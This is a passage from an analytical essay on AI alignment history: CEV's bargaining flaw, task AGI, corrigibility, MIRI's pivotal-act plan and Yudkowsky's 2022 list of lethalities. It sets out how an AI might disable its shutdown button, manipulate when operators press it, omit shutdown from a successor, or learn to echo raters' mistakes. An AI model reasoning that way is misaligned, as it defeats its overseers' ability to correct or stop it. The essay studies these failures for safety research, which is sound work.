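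Another of Cederborg's examples undermines the reassurance to vegans. Todd and Jeff both campaign for animals, but Todd wants to end suffering, while Jeff wants people to have the correct morality and thinks that those who still eat meat after reflection deserve punishment. Cederborg argues that one Jeff would have more influence in the parliament than many Todds. Vegans might still get their way, but those who most wanted to hurt someone would do most of the bargaining.

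Newberry and Ord claim that their parliament resists fanaticism, because a theory gets no extra delegates for holding that every issue is vitally important. That is true, but the trolls don't need extra delegates, since their influence comes from how much everyone else fears them. The danger is also smaller in the model's original use, because a person unsure about morality needn't give any weight to a theory that requires universal torture, whereas CEV has to include everyone alive, whatever they want.

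### A bad baseline or a bad idea

Yudkowsky calls the objection "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from the random-dictator baseline. He doesn't withdraw anything else about how CEV combines people's wishes. The objection doesn't affect how individuals are extrapolated, because Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents one person perfectly. It also doesn't apply to the 2004 essay's optional rules on agreement, which don't involve a lottery and would make a plan for Hell easier to block than to carry out. Yudkowsky doesn't say in the note what should replace the baseline.

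Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list other disagreement points, and some would be no better. One is the worst available outcome for each party, which would start the 99% at −100 instead of −0.01 and make them even more desperate for a deal. Another is that nothing happens without an agreement. This would take away the trolls' chance of creating Hell, but if everyone has to agree, a person who hates other people's happiness could block every improvement.

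Cederborg proposed a different repair, in which the AI would ignore any preference about a person in the extrapolation base unless it expressed concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would no longer count, so the heretics wouldn't have to make concessions to avoid punishment.

He offers the rule as a direction to explore and doesn't claim that it would make the AI safe. He thinks that giving people some influence over the wishes that concern them is necessary but not sufficient. The rule leaves difficult cases open, such as a fanatic who sincerely believes that punishment will save Steve's soul and so might count as concerned for Steve's well-being. It also covers only people in the base, so it wouldn't stop a selfish majority from enslaving artificial people for its own comfort.

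Cederborg also thinks that an AI with this rule would no longer be carrying out humanity's CEV. He objects to any AI that does what a group wants, because a group of billions will have wishes about Steve, and Steve will have almost no say in which of those wishes the AI adopts. This is a much larger objection than the one Yudkowsky accepted, since anyone who agrees with it has to give up the group as the source of the AI's goal. Yudkowsky treats the lottery as a bad place to start bargaining, which leaves room to look for a better one.

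The parliament example supports Yudkowsky's narrower conclusion better than Cederborg's broader one. It shows that one bargaining rule is disastrous, but other rules might protect Steve well enough, and people who had thought for longer might want to protect one another. Cederborg replies that Steve's fate would then depend entirely on what billions of other people turn out to want, when a design could guarantee him a say. But programmers would have to write that guarantee into the AI as a moral rule, which Yudkowsky had refused to do in 2004.

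### "Baseline humans"

Yudkowsky also makes a concession that matters more for CEV's future. He writes that anyone who can't reliably spot a problem like this one isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that this may include him. He adds that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even if they had a long time to deliberate. Baseline humans are people with the intelligence they have now.

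The main text of the Arbital page is more hopeful than the 2023 note about what a simpler concept and a long wait for AGI might make possible. In the note, Yudkowsky says that extra time probably wouldn't be enough for people as they are. He doesn't mention that a much simpler version of CEV might still be within their reach.

Yudkowsky also doesn't restrict the warning to the first AI. A task AGI could end the emergency without making anyone smarter, in which case baseline humans would build the second AI too. Taken literally, the note means CEV should wait until someone more capable can attempt it, whether that capability comes from raising human intelligence or from something else. He left his older advice about the second AI unchanged, so the page now has two different answers about when to try CEV.

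He also kept the opening description of CEV as the ideal thing to do with a perfectly aligned superintelligence, though in the note he doubts whether people like him can carry it out.

The flaw's history gives Yudkowsky some support. In *A short summary of what I have been posting about on LessWrong*, Cederborg notes that it went undetected for more than a decade, and takes this as evidence that analysing goals for an AI is difficult. Yet Cederborg, a baseline human, found it with a thought experiment, so ordinary people can make some progress. Yudkowsky's test is whether they can do it reliably, and one success after more than ten years isn't very reassuring about the flaws nobody has found.

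### Whether a task AGI would leave time to choose

Cederborg concluded that people should start work on the problem now. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, by Cederborg and Chi, is about whether a goal would be good for people if an AI successfully pursued it, which is a separate question from how to make an AI pursue it. The post warns that nobody has a research project devoted to this question, and that developers may partly lock in a goal just by building a sufficiently helpful AI assistant. Chi wrote mainly to make Cederborg's ideas clearer, and disagrees with some details.

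In later exchanges, Cederborg answered people who thought a limited first AI would make this work less urgent. He pointed out that a task AGI is the first step in Arbital's own plan for reaching CEV. If that step succeeds, people will still have to decide what goal to give a sovereign.

The people choosing a goal for a sovereign AI may have to decide quickly, even if the first AI has shut down every rival project. Cederborg imagines that the first AI acts only on resolutions of the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members each have a veto. These five governments have agreed on a goal for the sovereign but want to study it further. Then a political movement with different values comes close to taking power in one of the five countries. If it wins, it could permanently block the launch, so the current governments have a reason to launch the sovereign before they finish checking the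 goal.

Cederborg also doubts that the first AI would help much with the choice. An AI that follows instructions can't recognise a bad goal unless someone has already told it how to judge goals, which nobody knows how to do. If its idea of "explaining" something to a researcher was slightly wrong, it might persuade them to choose a terrible goal without noticing a problem. He accepts that such an AI might be very useful, but argues that people shouldn't count on it.

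One commenter agreed that analysing goals was valuable but wanted to start with AIs that follow instructions, because developers are already trying to build those and would rather have an AI that serves their own goals than everyone's. Another was happy for Cederborg to recruit new people but wasn't convinced that existing safety researchers should switch, and suspected that some people already work on the problem without saying so. This commenter also thought the problem needed careful input from many cultures, which AI couldn't speed up much; if so, Cederborg has another reason to begin early.

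Someone else argued that nobody should ever build a sovereign AI. Cederborg replied that this would settle the matter only if nobody ever did build one. Another reader liked his analysis of the parliament but expected a real superintelligence to have far messier goals than the ones he had studied, which would limit how much anyone could predict from such work.

None of these replies shows that a task AGI would provide enough time or help, so Cederborg's case for doing some of the work now holds up. It is harder to say how much to do now, because a well-chosen goal for a sovereign is useful only if people survive the first AI and learn how to give the next one that goal.

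## Task-directed and corrigible AGI become the first target

Yudkowsky replaced CEV as the first target with a task AGI, which Bostrom would call a genie. Its makers still have to align it, but they have fewer things to get right than they would with CEV and are more likely to survive their mistakes.

The usual example of an order is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules. Nobody knows how to do this, and an AI that could do it would be good enough at biology and engineering to be very dangerous. But the order can be stated in one sentence, and the operators can check the result. Rob Bensinger of MIRI uses "strawberry alignment" for the ability to use an AGI safely on a task like this, and "CEV alignment" for the ability to use one safely to implement something like CEV. He drew the distinction in the LessWrong comments on Yudkowsky's *Six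 Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022).

### Fewer things that have to go right

An AI told to grow two strawberries has much less to gain after the second than one told to grow as many as possible, which could always use another planet to grow more. But the AI with the limited goal might still use a lot of resources to make sure it has counted correctly, so its operators have to limit its effort as well as the number of strawberries.

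The operators can also answer questions before the AI starts and while it works, so they don't have to write down everything they care about in advance. According to Arbital, this helps only if the AI recognises when a situation is ambiguous, because an AI that is sure it knows what a strawberry is won't ask.

People who ask an AI for two strawberries also want the laboratory, the town and the atmosphere left roughly as they were, even though the order doesn't mention them. A "low impact" AI would do its job while changing little else. This is difficult because every action changes something, so the AI needs some way to tell which changes matter. In the 2022 discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that anyone could define low impact without giving the AI a lot of information about human values, which the task approach was supposed to avoid.

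Bensinger suggested restricting what the AI thinks about, not just what it does. For example, it might think only about objects smaller than 10 micrometres, or only about a particular five-cubic-foot volume of space. Wentworth replied that side effects don't stop at the edge of the space. An AI that builds nanotechnology inside a one-metre cube and ignores everything outside might give off as much heat as a nuclear weapon.

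Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physics allows. He had in mind a much weaker AI that would do vast amounts of reasoning at the level of a junior Google engineer, with rare, short bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. Its makers could put the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon and watch for toxic waste. The waste might still be dangerous, but the AI wouldn't have designed it to escape notice, because it wouldn't be thinking about anyone who might notice. For the same reason, people would have a better chance of shutting the AI down if it went wrong. Bensinger had a hunch that this kind of control over an AI's attention would get humanity more than 80% of the way to safety. He didn't know what research would produce it, and he hoped nobody would have to rely on his hunch.

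MIRI also wanted the first AGI to have as few abilities as the job allowed. MIRI (2017) called such a system "minimal aligned AGI" in its December fundraising post, which some readers took to mean an AGI that is only minimally aligned. MIRI corrected them in a follow-up, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. Developers should work as hard as they can on safety and also leave out every ability they don't need, since each extra one is something else to align. They shouldn't rely on the system's limited abilities to keep them safe, because it should fail safely even if it turns out much smarter than they intended.

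One reader asked whether developers could run a system with a known flaw if they kept it too small for the flaw to show. The reply was that developers who depend heavily on this for their first AGI are probably already in serious trouble. It is better to design an AI that doesn't look for solutions to problems its makers don't want solved than one that looks for them and fails because it lacks the hardware.

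### An off switch the AI has no reason to fight

All of this assumes that the operators can stop the AI when they notice a mistake. Yudkowsky had been asking since at least 2013 how to build an AI with no incentive to remove its own shutdown button. He took up the problem formally in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper he wrote with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong.

An AI can have a reason to resist shutdown without fearing death or disliking its operators. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing its job and 0 if someone stops it, there is a 40% chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and the effort of disabling the button lowers its score by 1. Its expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it. Whatever the job is, an AI that is trying to finish it will disable the button unless doing so takes too much effort or is too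 likely to fail.

The obvious repair is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. But if the reward is too small, the AI will still protect itself, and if it is too large, the AI will press the button itself or annoy people until they do. Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's, sets the reward so that the AI expects to score the same either way. The AI gets a normal utility function, U_N, for when nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, for when somebody does, plus a correction, θ:

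U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + θ if somebody presses it

θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

E means the expected value, which the AI works out separately for each course of action it might take before anyone presses the button.

In the example, let U_S be 2 if the AI shuts down properly after a press and 0 if it carries on. The correction is then 10 − 2 = 8. The AI expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (2 + 8) = 10 if it leaves the button alone and still expects 9 if it disables the button, so it leaves the button alone. It has no reason to press the button either, because a press is also worth 10. The correction stays fixed after a press, so the AI then gets 2 + 8 = 10 for shutting down and 0 + 8 = 8 for carrying on.

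The formula removes the incentive to fight the button but creates other problems. The AI's expected score is now E[U_N | not pressed], however likely a press is, so it can raise that score by influencing *when* people press. Suppose the job is equally likely to turn out well, for 10 points, or badly, for 2. If presses are unrelated to the result, the AI expects 6. But if it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the job is going badly, every case without a press is a good one. The correction then tops up the bad cases to match, and the AI expects 10. It would give up nearly 4 points to make this arrangement, although the job goes no better than before. The paper calls this managing the news.

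An AI that is indifferent to its shutdown button also has no reason to protect it. When it builds a second AI to help with the job, it will leave out the shutdown mechanism if that saves a little effort. Pressing the button would then stop only the first AI. Utility indifference therefore falls short of what Yudkowsky wanted at the 2013 meeting, which was an AI that would protect its button from stray lasers but not from its programmers.

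"Corrigibility" describes an AI that shuts down when told to. The AI should neither prevent nor cause the shutdown order, and it should pass the same behaviour on to any system it builds and any modified version of itself. The paper concludes that none of the proposals it examines has been shown to do all of this, even in a model with one shutdown button and a couple of decisions.

### Why CEV didn't need one

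If CEV worked perfectly, it would not need an off switch, because correction is already part of its goal. Operators who used the switch against its judgement would be overruling a better-informed version of everyone, including themselves.

A task AGI has to accept correction because its makers know that its goal is incomplete. The order about the strawberries leaves out nearly everything people care about, and the restrictions on effort and side effects are approximations. The AI has to shut down when told to, even when it is right that shutting down would interfere with its task.

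Wentworth argued that the two designs overlap. Most people would like an AI to accept correction, so an AI that maximises CEV should be corrigible to some degree, and this might help it recover from errors in its first idea of what people want. He wouldn't rely on this without theory and experiments showing how large an error it could correct. The AI would be using a partly mistaken idea of human wishes to decide whether humans want to correct it, so it would fail to detect a bad enough mistake.

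Correction has a drawback, because somebody has to be in charge of it. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* ranks an autonomous AGI as the hardest kind of Friendly AI to build, but the one with the least moral hazard, meaning the least temptation for its operators to misuse it. Operators who can stop a task AGI when it makes a mistake can also choose what it does the rest of the time.

### A task, then time to think

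MIRI put the two AIs into a sequence in its 2017 fundraising post. It began with the future it wanted and asked what would probably have to come before it. In chronological order, the result goes like this:

1. A careful project builds an AGI with only the abilities it needs, and understands in detail how it works.
2. The project uses it for a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks, which produce a "risk-mitigating technology".
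3. That technology ends the acute risk period, during which somebody could cause an existential catastrophe with AGI.
4. A stable period follows, in which people can improve their own judgement and solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous AI.
5. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can and brings it about.

Elsewhere, Yudkowsky calls the third step a pivotal act, though MIRI doesn't use the phrase in the post. MIRI chose this order because it thought very little could yet be said with confidence about what a good long-run future looks like. It expected anyone who rushed to lock in such a future to make catastrophic mistakes in both describing and building it.

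*Two clarifications* explains that the list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well. At least two readers had mistaken it for a plan for MIRI to build the AGI. MIRI's own research focused on an earlier step, helping developers choose kinds of AI that people can understand and align. In 2004, the institute had intended to build the superintelligence itself.

Yudkowsky has been reluctant to say what the act would be. He gives the example of tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, but adds that he wouldn't actually do this. It would be far from the easiest act to align, because the machines would have to operate in the open world, with its countless complicated details. He says he has in mind an act that would be easier to align, but that it is just as far outside what people will discuss politically. The act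 has to happen while only a few groups have AGI. Even if much else goes well, he expects that period to last between three months and two years before too many others can destroy the world with AGI.

Yudkowsky described the sort of project that might manage this in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. MIRI published it in May 2022. He expected that, for at least a year, the project would have an AGI but be unable to align it well enough to perform even a "minimal act" that would stop others from destroying the world. During that period, anyone who stole the code could remove the safeguards, turn up the power and kill everybody. The project would therefore need strict secrecy, a lead of about two years over its rivals, and leaders who understood how dangerous alignment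 is. He thought no existing project was close to good enough.

CEV still has a place in this document. Yudkowsky considers a project's commitment to the common good adequate only if its leaders are explicitly committed to "something like coherent extrapolated volition as a long-run goal". They must also put avoiding harm ahead of everything that merely seems like a good idea to them.

He insists on this because he expects the first task AGI's operators to control powerful AI after the act. Their machine would be far weaker than a real superintelligence and couldn't defend anyone against one, and they would barely be able to run it safely. They couldn't let other groups use AGI freely, because any of them might create a superintelligence by accident, so running further jobs on the original machine would be simpler and safer. One command structure would then have a veto over every powerful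 use of AI, including raising human intelligence, copying human minds into computers and building "a cleaner and more stable AGI to run a CEV".

Yudkowsky writes that nearly all the value of the future could be lost for good if the people in charge didn't favour something like CEV. If somebody on Earth decided that emulated minds weren't real people, and 99.9% of the universe's thinking beings had no civil rights as a result, he thinks that might be much worse than a universe full of paperclips.

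This veto is far broader than the one Yudkowsky gives the contributors' extrapolated selves on Arbital, because living people with ordinary faults would decide whether anyone may attempt CEV at all. The plan's only protection is choosing the right people beforehand. This is a large concession from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else.

MIRI also never explained why it had changed the sequence. In the comments on *Two clarifications*, a reader the author calls Issa pointed out that MIRI had gone from "build a Sovereign" to building a task AGI first without saying why, and wondered whether minimal aligned AGI was now a third stage before the other two. The fundraising post argues against choosing humanity's future in a hurry, and Arbital gives Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking CEV too hard for a first attempt. Those are reasons to prefer the new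 order, but nothing in the post answers Issa's question about what had changed MIRI's mind.

### Porter and Bensinger on which to build first

In the 2022 discussion, Mitchell Porter argued for the old order, with CEV as the first target. Bensinger had written that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, which surprised Porter because he thought the core of MIRI's strategy was still something like CEV. Bensinger replied with the 2017 sequence. He expected humanity to eventually build an AI that does "something vaguely CEV-like" if all went well, but he wouldn't say that MIRI's research was about CEV at all. He thought nearly all of the field's attention should go to surviving long enough to attempt CEV.

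Porter asked whether the field was in trouble because MIRI had worked on alignment in general and neglected CEV. Bensinger thought that focusing on CEV would, if anything, have left the field worse off, because it was struggling to solve strawberry alignment in time and CEV alignment was much harder.

Porter strongly disagreed with this strategy once he understood it. As he saw it, the plan was for the first group with AGI to take over the world, install a benevolent interim regime, avoid any deadly mistake while holding a monopoly on AGI, and work out later what to do with its power. He wanted researchers to finish the theory of CEV and spread it widely before AGI arrives, so that whoever builds AGI first will already know what to do with it.

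Porter admitted both plans were utopian. His own requires flawed humans to work out, before superintelligence exists, how to use it safely, and the other requires them to use it for a long time without ruining everything. He thought alignment researchers should design an AI that is safe and humane in itself, and leave most of the strategy to national-security officials.

Bensinger answered that he thought CEV would take decades of experience with working AGI, because the early systems were bound to have bugs, and the equivalent of centuries of progress on questions such as how human brains encode morality. He put most of his probability on AGI arriving in something like 8 or 25 years. He could imagine endorsing Porter's plan given 200 years or more, but he expected a period in which people could build AGI and couldn't yet give it CEV, and he thought a plan had to keep everyone alive through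 that period.

He also denied that going straight to CEV would avoid taking over the world, because a project that launches a CEV sovereign takes over just as much and has less time to decide what future to aim for. He thought his own plan was, if anything, less of a takeover, especially if the operators used the stable period to debate with the rest of the world whether to run CEV and which version. He rejected the idea that researchers should leave this to the military because it doesn't feel like science.

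His third answer was that doing a task first doesn't oblige anyone to wait. If CEV turned out to be easy, people could complete the pivotal act and run CEV soon afterwards. The task gives humanity "the option of waiting", and he couldn't see why humanity would be worse off with that option.

Porter didn't accept the estimate of decades, which he called a guess. He pointed to June Ku's work at metaethical.ai as a very promising blueprint that nobody was refining. He also expected AI itself to help finish the theory, perhaps by extracting the details of human thought from data about brains and behaviour. He thought any interim regime would be very unstable. Restricting GPUs wouldn't work forever, because people can compute in other ways, and whoever ran the AGI would be tempted to use it for purposes unrelated to safety, "even if it were the NSA or the UN Security Council".

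Yudkowsky sided with Bensinger. He said of CEV that he had "written it off" as an option for a first try at superintelligence, and called it a luxury target for which there was less than no room. He also expected strawberry alignment to be too hard for the people attempting it.

### Whether strawberries are easier

Bensinger's case depends on the task being easier than CEV, but the researcher Vanessa Kosoy suspected that CEV might be easier. She thought that the utility function of a given agent is a natural mathematical idea with a probably fairly short definition, while "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not, because "undesirable" depends on an enormous amount of unstated detail. Wentworth similarly argued that an AI needs human values for either job and that, once it has them, it doesn't need anything else.

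Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and we knew what it was, we wouldn't need CEV. He had made the same point to his mailing list in 2004. In 2022 he added that training makes the problem worse, because developers can collect data on what people want only while an AI is weak enough to be safe, when its options are fairly ordinary. They then need the AI to apply what it learned to options nobody has seen, at a level of intelligence where it could fool or kill the people rating its answers. He thought corrigibility would be much easier to train under those conditions. But he still believed that there is "a rescuable truth about what we want", and described CEV as his long, informal attempt to say what that truth is.

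Kosoy thought the problem was tractable. In her proposal, PreDCA, an AI looks for programs that the physical universe was running before the AI was switched on. It treats some of these as agents, in particular those that could have prevented it from being switched on, and infers what they want. Killing or deceiving people afterwards can't change the answer, because it depends on programs that ran earlier. This avoids the problem of the manipulated raters. But PreDCA relies on humans having "approximately well-defined utility functions", and Yudkowsky's example of circular pizza preferences illustrates why he doubts that they do.

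Bensinger then conceded that corrigibility might not be strictly easier than CEV, and might even be harder, but he couldn't imagine anyone getting CEV running within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI. He also thought a rushed CEV would be more dangerous, because a CEV that was 95% right would carry a greater risk of suffering on an astronomical scale than a strawberry AGI that was 95% right.

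Kosoy could imagine how this might happen. An AI might decide that people want some suffering to exist and create far too much, or keep everyone alive forever in complete sensory deprivation. She didn't find either very likely, and Bensinger said he had meant a small chance of something terrible. Wentworth added that the risk depends on what "95%" means. An estimate of human wishes that is off by 5% everywhere would give a future within 5% of the best one, but an estimate that is wildly wrong in 5% of cases could be disastrous, particularly if it rates a bad future as wonderful, because an optimising AI would choose that future.

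Wentworth's distinction also helps explain why a small mistake in specifying a task is less dangerous than one in specifying an open-ended goal. An AI with an open-ended goal searches through all possible futures and tends to find whatever its makers got most wrong. An AI restricted to working inside a cube for an afternoon searches far fewer futures, but only if the restrictions work, and Kosoy and Wentworth were right that nobody had shown how to write them without including a good part of human values. The task is probably easier, though by less than Bensinger first claimed, and mostly because the AI can stop early.

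### What would settle the dispute

Porter and Bensinger didn't disagree much about when AGI would come. Porter called his own timelines "very short". Bensinger thought they really disagreed only about how hard CEV is, and would otherwise have roughly the same intuitions.

Bensinger has the better case on that question, although his estimate of decades is a guess. Eighteen years after the essay, Porter's best evidence that CEV could be finished quickly was one blueprint that nobody was working on. Porter also hoped that AI would help, but Bensinger pointed out that people couldn't trust an AI's arguments about CEV unless it was already fairly well aligned, because an unaligned AI could produce arguments that merely sound right. Porter's fastest route to CEV therefore seems to require something close to a trustworthy task AGI along the way.

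Porter thought he and Bensinger disagreed about more than the difficulty of CEV. He also thought it implausible that anyone could pause the world and keep it paused, and here he has the stronger argument. Before anyone can wait, somebody must do something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building AGI, and then go on preventing them. Bensinger acknowledged serious risks and moral hazards, whoever was in charge, and said he shared Porter's pessimism about any group that would feel inclined to give in to temptation. He preferred those risks to giving up. That is a fair reply to someone who proposes doing nothing, but it doesn't make the interim regime any more likely to last.

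If CEV can't be ready by the time AGI arrives, Porter's plan isn't available, however badly people would behave with a task AGI. But Bensinger's plan also fails if they would behave badly enough, and proving that CEV is hard doesn't change that. Doing the task first is the better bet as long as there is a reasonable chance that some group can be trusted to give up its power later, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he knew of no project that a researcher who cared about the common good could join.

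## The 2022 list of lethalities and after: both routes judged out of reach

Yudkowsky's account of what an adequate AGI project would need came out on 30 May 2022. In June he followed it with a long list of "lethalities", his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. Item 24 is his most direct comparison of CEV with the approach that replaced it. He argues that nobody is on course to safely build either a CEV-style sovereign or a corrigible AGI.

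### What he would settle for

Yudkowsky starts by saying he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that anything better would be "a nice luxury". He doesn't ask for a proof of safety, a superintelligence with exactly human values, or an AI that can settle moral dilemmas on which sensible people disagree.

He set the bar this low because he thought nearly all the difficulty was in reaching it. As things stood, he expected a powerful AGI to kill everyone almost certainly. If a team could make that meaningfully less likely, he thought it could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort.

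Yudkowsky writes that if there are any survivors, "you solved alignment", and that he no longer cares what method achieves this. Much of the 2004 essay doesn't matter by that standard. For example, how an AI should weigh a determined minority against a muddled majority matters only if people survive.

He doesn't claim any of this is impossible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to a change in how programmers build neural networks. For decades most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that pass training signals badly through many layers. ReLU, the function that later became popular, just returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Alignment may have equally simple solutions,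 but Yudkowsky expects people to make their first dangerous attempt without them.

### Why nobody could teach CEV on a first try

In item 24, Yudkowsky describes a CEV-style sovereign as an AI that wants exactly what people's extrapolated volitions want, so it would be safe to let it shape the whole future without accepting any human attempt to stop it. He says such a sovereign is far out of reach for a first attempt at AGI. He had accepted since 2004 that programmers couldn't write out human values by hand. He now says they couldn't teach an AI those values on the first try either, because the values are "too weird and complicated".

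This is a stronger objection than the ones on Arbital. His 2004 and Arbital designs both relied on teaching, so if teaching fails, neither works as a first attempt.

Item 24 is brief about why it would fail, but other items on the list give more of the reasons. One is that training an AI on a goal doesn't necessarily give it that goal. Natural selection "trained" humans on a single exact measure, how well they passed on their genes. But humans ended up wanting food, sex and many other things that used to serve that purpose, and when they became clever enough they invented contraception. Yudkowsky stresses how late this happened. For most of human history people's behaviour matched the measure fairly well, so an observer would have had little warning.

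Another reason is that the people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes, and the AI can learn those mistakes. The LessWrong user Towards_Keeperhood, whose January 2026 post set off the argument over the word "disavowed", gives a toy example. A chatbot contains a part called the critic, which learns to predict which replies human raters will reward. The developers hope the critic will learn to favour honest replies, which it could do by comparing each reply with what the chatbot believes. But it could just as easily compare each reply with what the chatbot thinks the rater believes.

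The two rules give the same result whenever the rater is right. When the rater is wrong, a reply that repeats the mistake scores higher than an honest one, so training favours telling people what they already think. Towards_Keeperhood warns that real systems are messier, and that today's language models probably behave well in large part because they are first trained on human writing.

CEV would make this problem worse. It depends on what people would want if they were free of such mistakes, but the raters who would have to mark the AI's answers make those mistakes themselves.

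Yudkowsky's most general argument is that the world corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals. If an AI has a false belief, some of its predictions will fail, and training can correct the belief. If it has a goal that gives good results in training but terrible results elsewhere, no failure in training will reveal the problem. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its goals do.

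This also weakens his 2004 hope that an AI could estimate extrapolated volition like any other question of fact. An AI that misjudges the mass of an electron will eventually get a surprising measurement, but if it misjudges what Fred would want after fifty more years of growing up, it may never find out, because nobody will ever meet that version of Fred.

### Why corrigibility goes against the grain

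Yudkowsky considers corrigible AGI the less hopeless of the two routes, but still "lethally unworkable". Such an AI's goals don't exactly match people's, yet it somehow doesn't kill them and take over the galaxies. It has to learn something simpler than CEV, but nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on, since, as he puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He says MIRI looked for a formula to remove that reason and failed to find one.

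Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with arithmetic. A system that has learned how addition works in general might be trained to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555, at least on problems like those in its training. But the exception is unconnected to anything else the system has learned, so it is unclear whether 222 + 223 should now be 445, as addition requires, or 556, to agree with the exception. The further new problems are from the training problems, the more likely the system is to follow the general rule.

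Yudkowsky thinks accepting shutdown is an exception of this kind, because planning towards a goal already implies not letting anyone stop you. It would be easier to give an AI a preference about something its general reasoning leaves open, such as whether strawberries are better than raspberries.

Yudkowsky's comparison to arithmetic assumes part of what he needs to show. No consistent system of addition lets 222 + 222 equal 555, but an agent can consistently prefer to obey a shutdown order. MIRI's failure to write down a good formula for such a preference is evidence that writing one is difficult, but it doesn't show that the preference contradicts intelligent planning the way a wrong sum contradicts arithmetic.

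### How people confuse the two

Yudkowsky warns that the two approaches fail for different reasons, and that people who switch between them without noticing can become confused about whether alignment has to be difficult.

He doesn't give an example, but someone told that human values are too complicated to teach might reply that the AI doesn't need to learn them all because its operators can correct it. Told that a powerful AI would resist correction, the same person might reply that it won't, because it will want what we want. Each answer might work for one kind of AI, but the second assumes the AI's values are already good enough that it doesn't need correcting. If it does need correcting, its operators can't rely on its values to make it accept correction.

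This doesn't rule out deliberate combinations, such as Wentworth's suggestion that an AI pursuing CEV would accept some correction. In his warning, Yudkowsky is best read as demanding that people say which property is supposed to keep everyone alive if the other fails.

Yudkowsky's remark that he had written CEV off for a first try also dates from 2022, in the discussion of his document on AGI projects. A defender of CEV quoted it without a date on LessWrong in January 2026, so readers could easily mistake it for a recent change of mind. In the 2022 discussion, he added that if some miracle let people align an AI well enough for the strawberry task, it wouldn't be enough to get CEV right on the first try.

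### From a pivotal act to a worldwide halt

By then Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped concentrating on alignment research. Bensinger explained that they thought MIRI's work was producing results, but too slowly to matter before AGI arrived. Some of MIRI's researchers continued that work. Bensinger hoped that hundreds of people would try different approaches, and that much of the field could then move to whichever worked best.

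In the list of lethalities, Yudkowsky sees little hope in simply not building AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He also argues that no weak and obviously safe AI could stop other developers, so he thought somebody would have to align an AGI strong enough for a pivotal act.

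In a March 2023 article for *Time* magazine, he called for something close to that complete stop. He argued for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

He explained in an interview soon afterwards that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong. It seemed "foolish and to lack dignity" not even to say what ought to be done. He had also heard that ordinary people were more willing to consider a halt than the people he had been talking to before. He was no more optimistic about the technical problem, but he had become somewhat less sure that a political solution was impossible.

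Even so, he didn't think limiting computing power would be enough to stop progress. Better algorithms would get more out of each calculation, so AI would keep improving, though more slowly. And the more capable the models were when the limits began, the less time people would have before the next ones became dangerous.

The interviewer asked what the plan was after that, and whether a few years of waiting would be enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky's later plan is to use the time to make some people more intelligent and leave any further attempt at alignment to them. This follows from his 2023 Arbital note, where he doubts that "baseline humans" should try to implement CEV even after long deliberation. It is also close to what Wei Dai remembers suggesting to him in 2004.

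The order of events has changed again. In his 2017 document, the operators of a task AGI might allow human intelligence enhancement, among other things, once their machine had ended the emergency. Now enhancement would come before any AGI, and governments rather than an AI would prevent the disaster in the meantime. This removes the operators' veto over everything that follows, one of the most worrying parts of the earlier plan. But governments would have to keep the ban in force for as long as the enhancement took. If it worked only on embryos, it would be about two decades before the first of them could do research.

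One critic of this sort of halt argued that arms control is a poor precedent. The great powers built large nuclear, biological and chemical arsenals, found that using them on one another made no sense, and only then signed treaties that limited themselves and kept others out. Under a halt, they would have to give up the most impressive AI before anyone had it. This objection is serious, although a country has less to gain from a weapon that it expects to kill its own citizens too. A halt therefore depends on governments believing something like Yudkowsky's argument.

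Smarter researchers would also have to get a dangerous AI right the first time, so enhancement helps only if it lets them foresee mistakes that people today would miss. Yudkowsky can cite the flaw in his parliamentary bargaining as one such mistake. Nobody knows how much more intelligence researchers would need to foresee enough of them.

### Carlsmith on AI that refuses to go rogue

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher about to join the AI company Anthropic, replied to one of its central arguments. As Carlsmith describes the argument, current training methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high marks in training, and those drives lead to catastrophe when the AIs become more powerful or meet unfamiliar situations.

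Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks AIs' motives may well be alien. He also grants that if an AI with slightly wrong values tries as hard as it can to shape the long-term future, it will produce a world worth almost nothing to people. It follows that current methods can't produce a safe sovereign.

He replies that nobody needs to build one. He wants AIs that follow instructions without "going rogue", by which he means things like resisting shutdown, resisting changes to their values or taking over the world. Such an AI has to reject certain actions, much as an honest person won't steal money even when they could do something useful with it, but it doesn't have to share anyone's idea of a good future.

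He breaks an AI's motives for going rogue, or not, into four parts:

- how satisfied it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue
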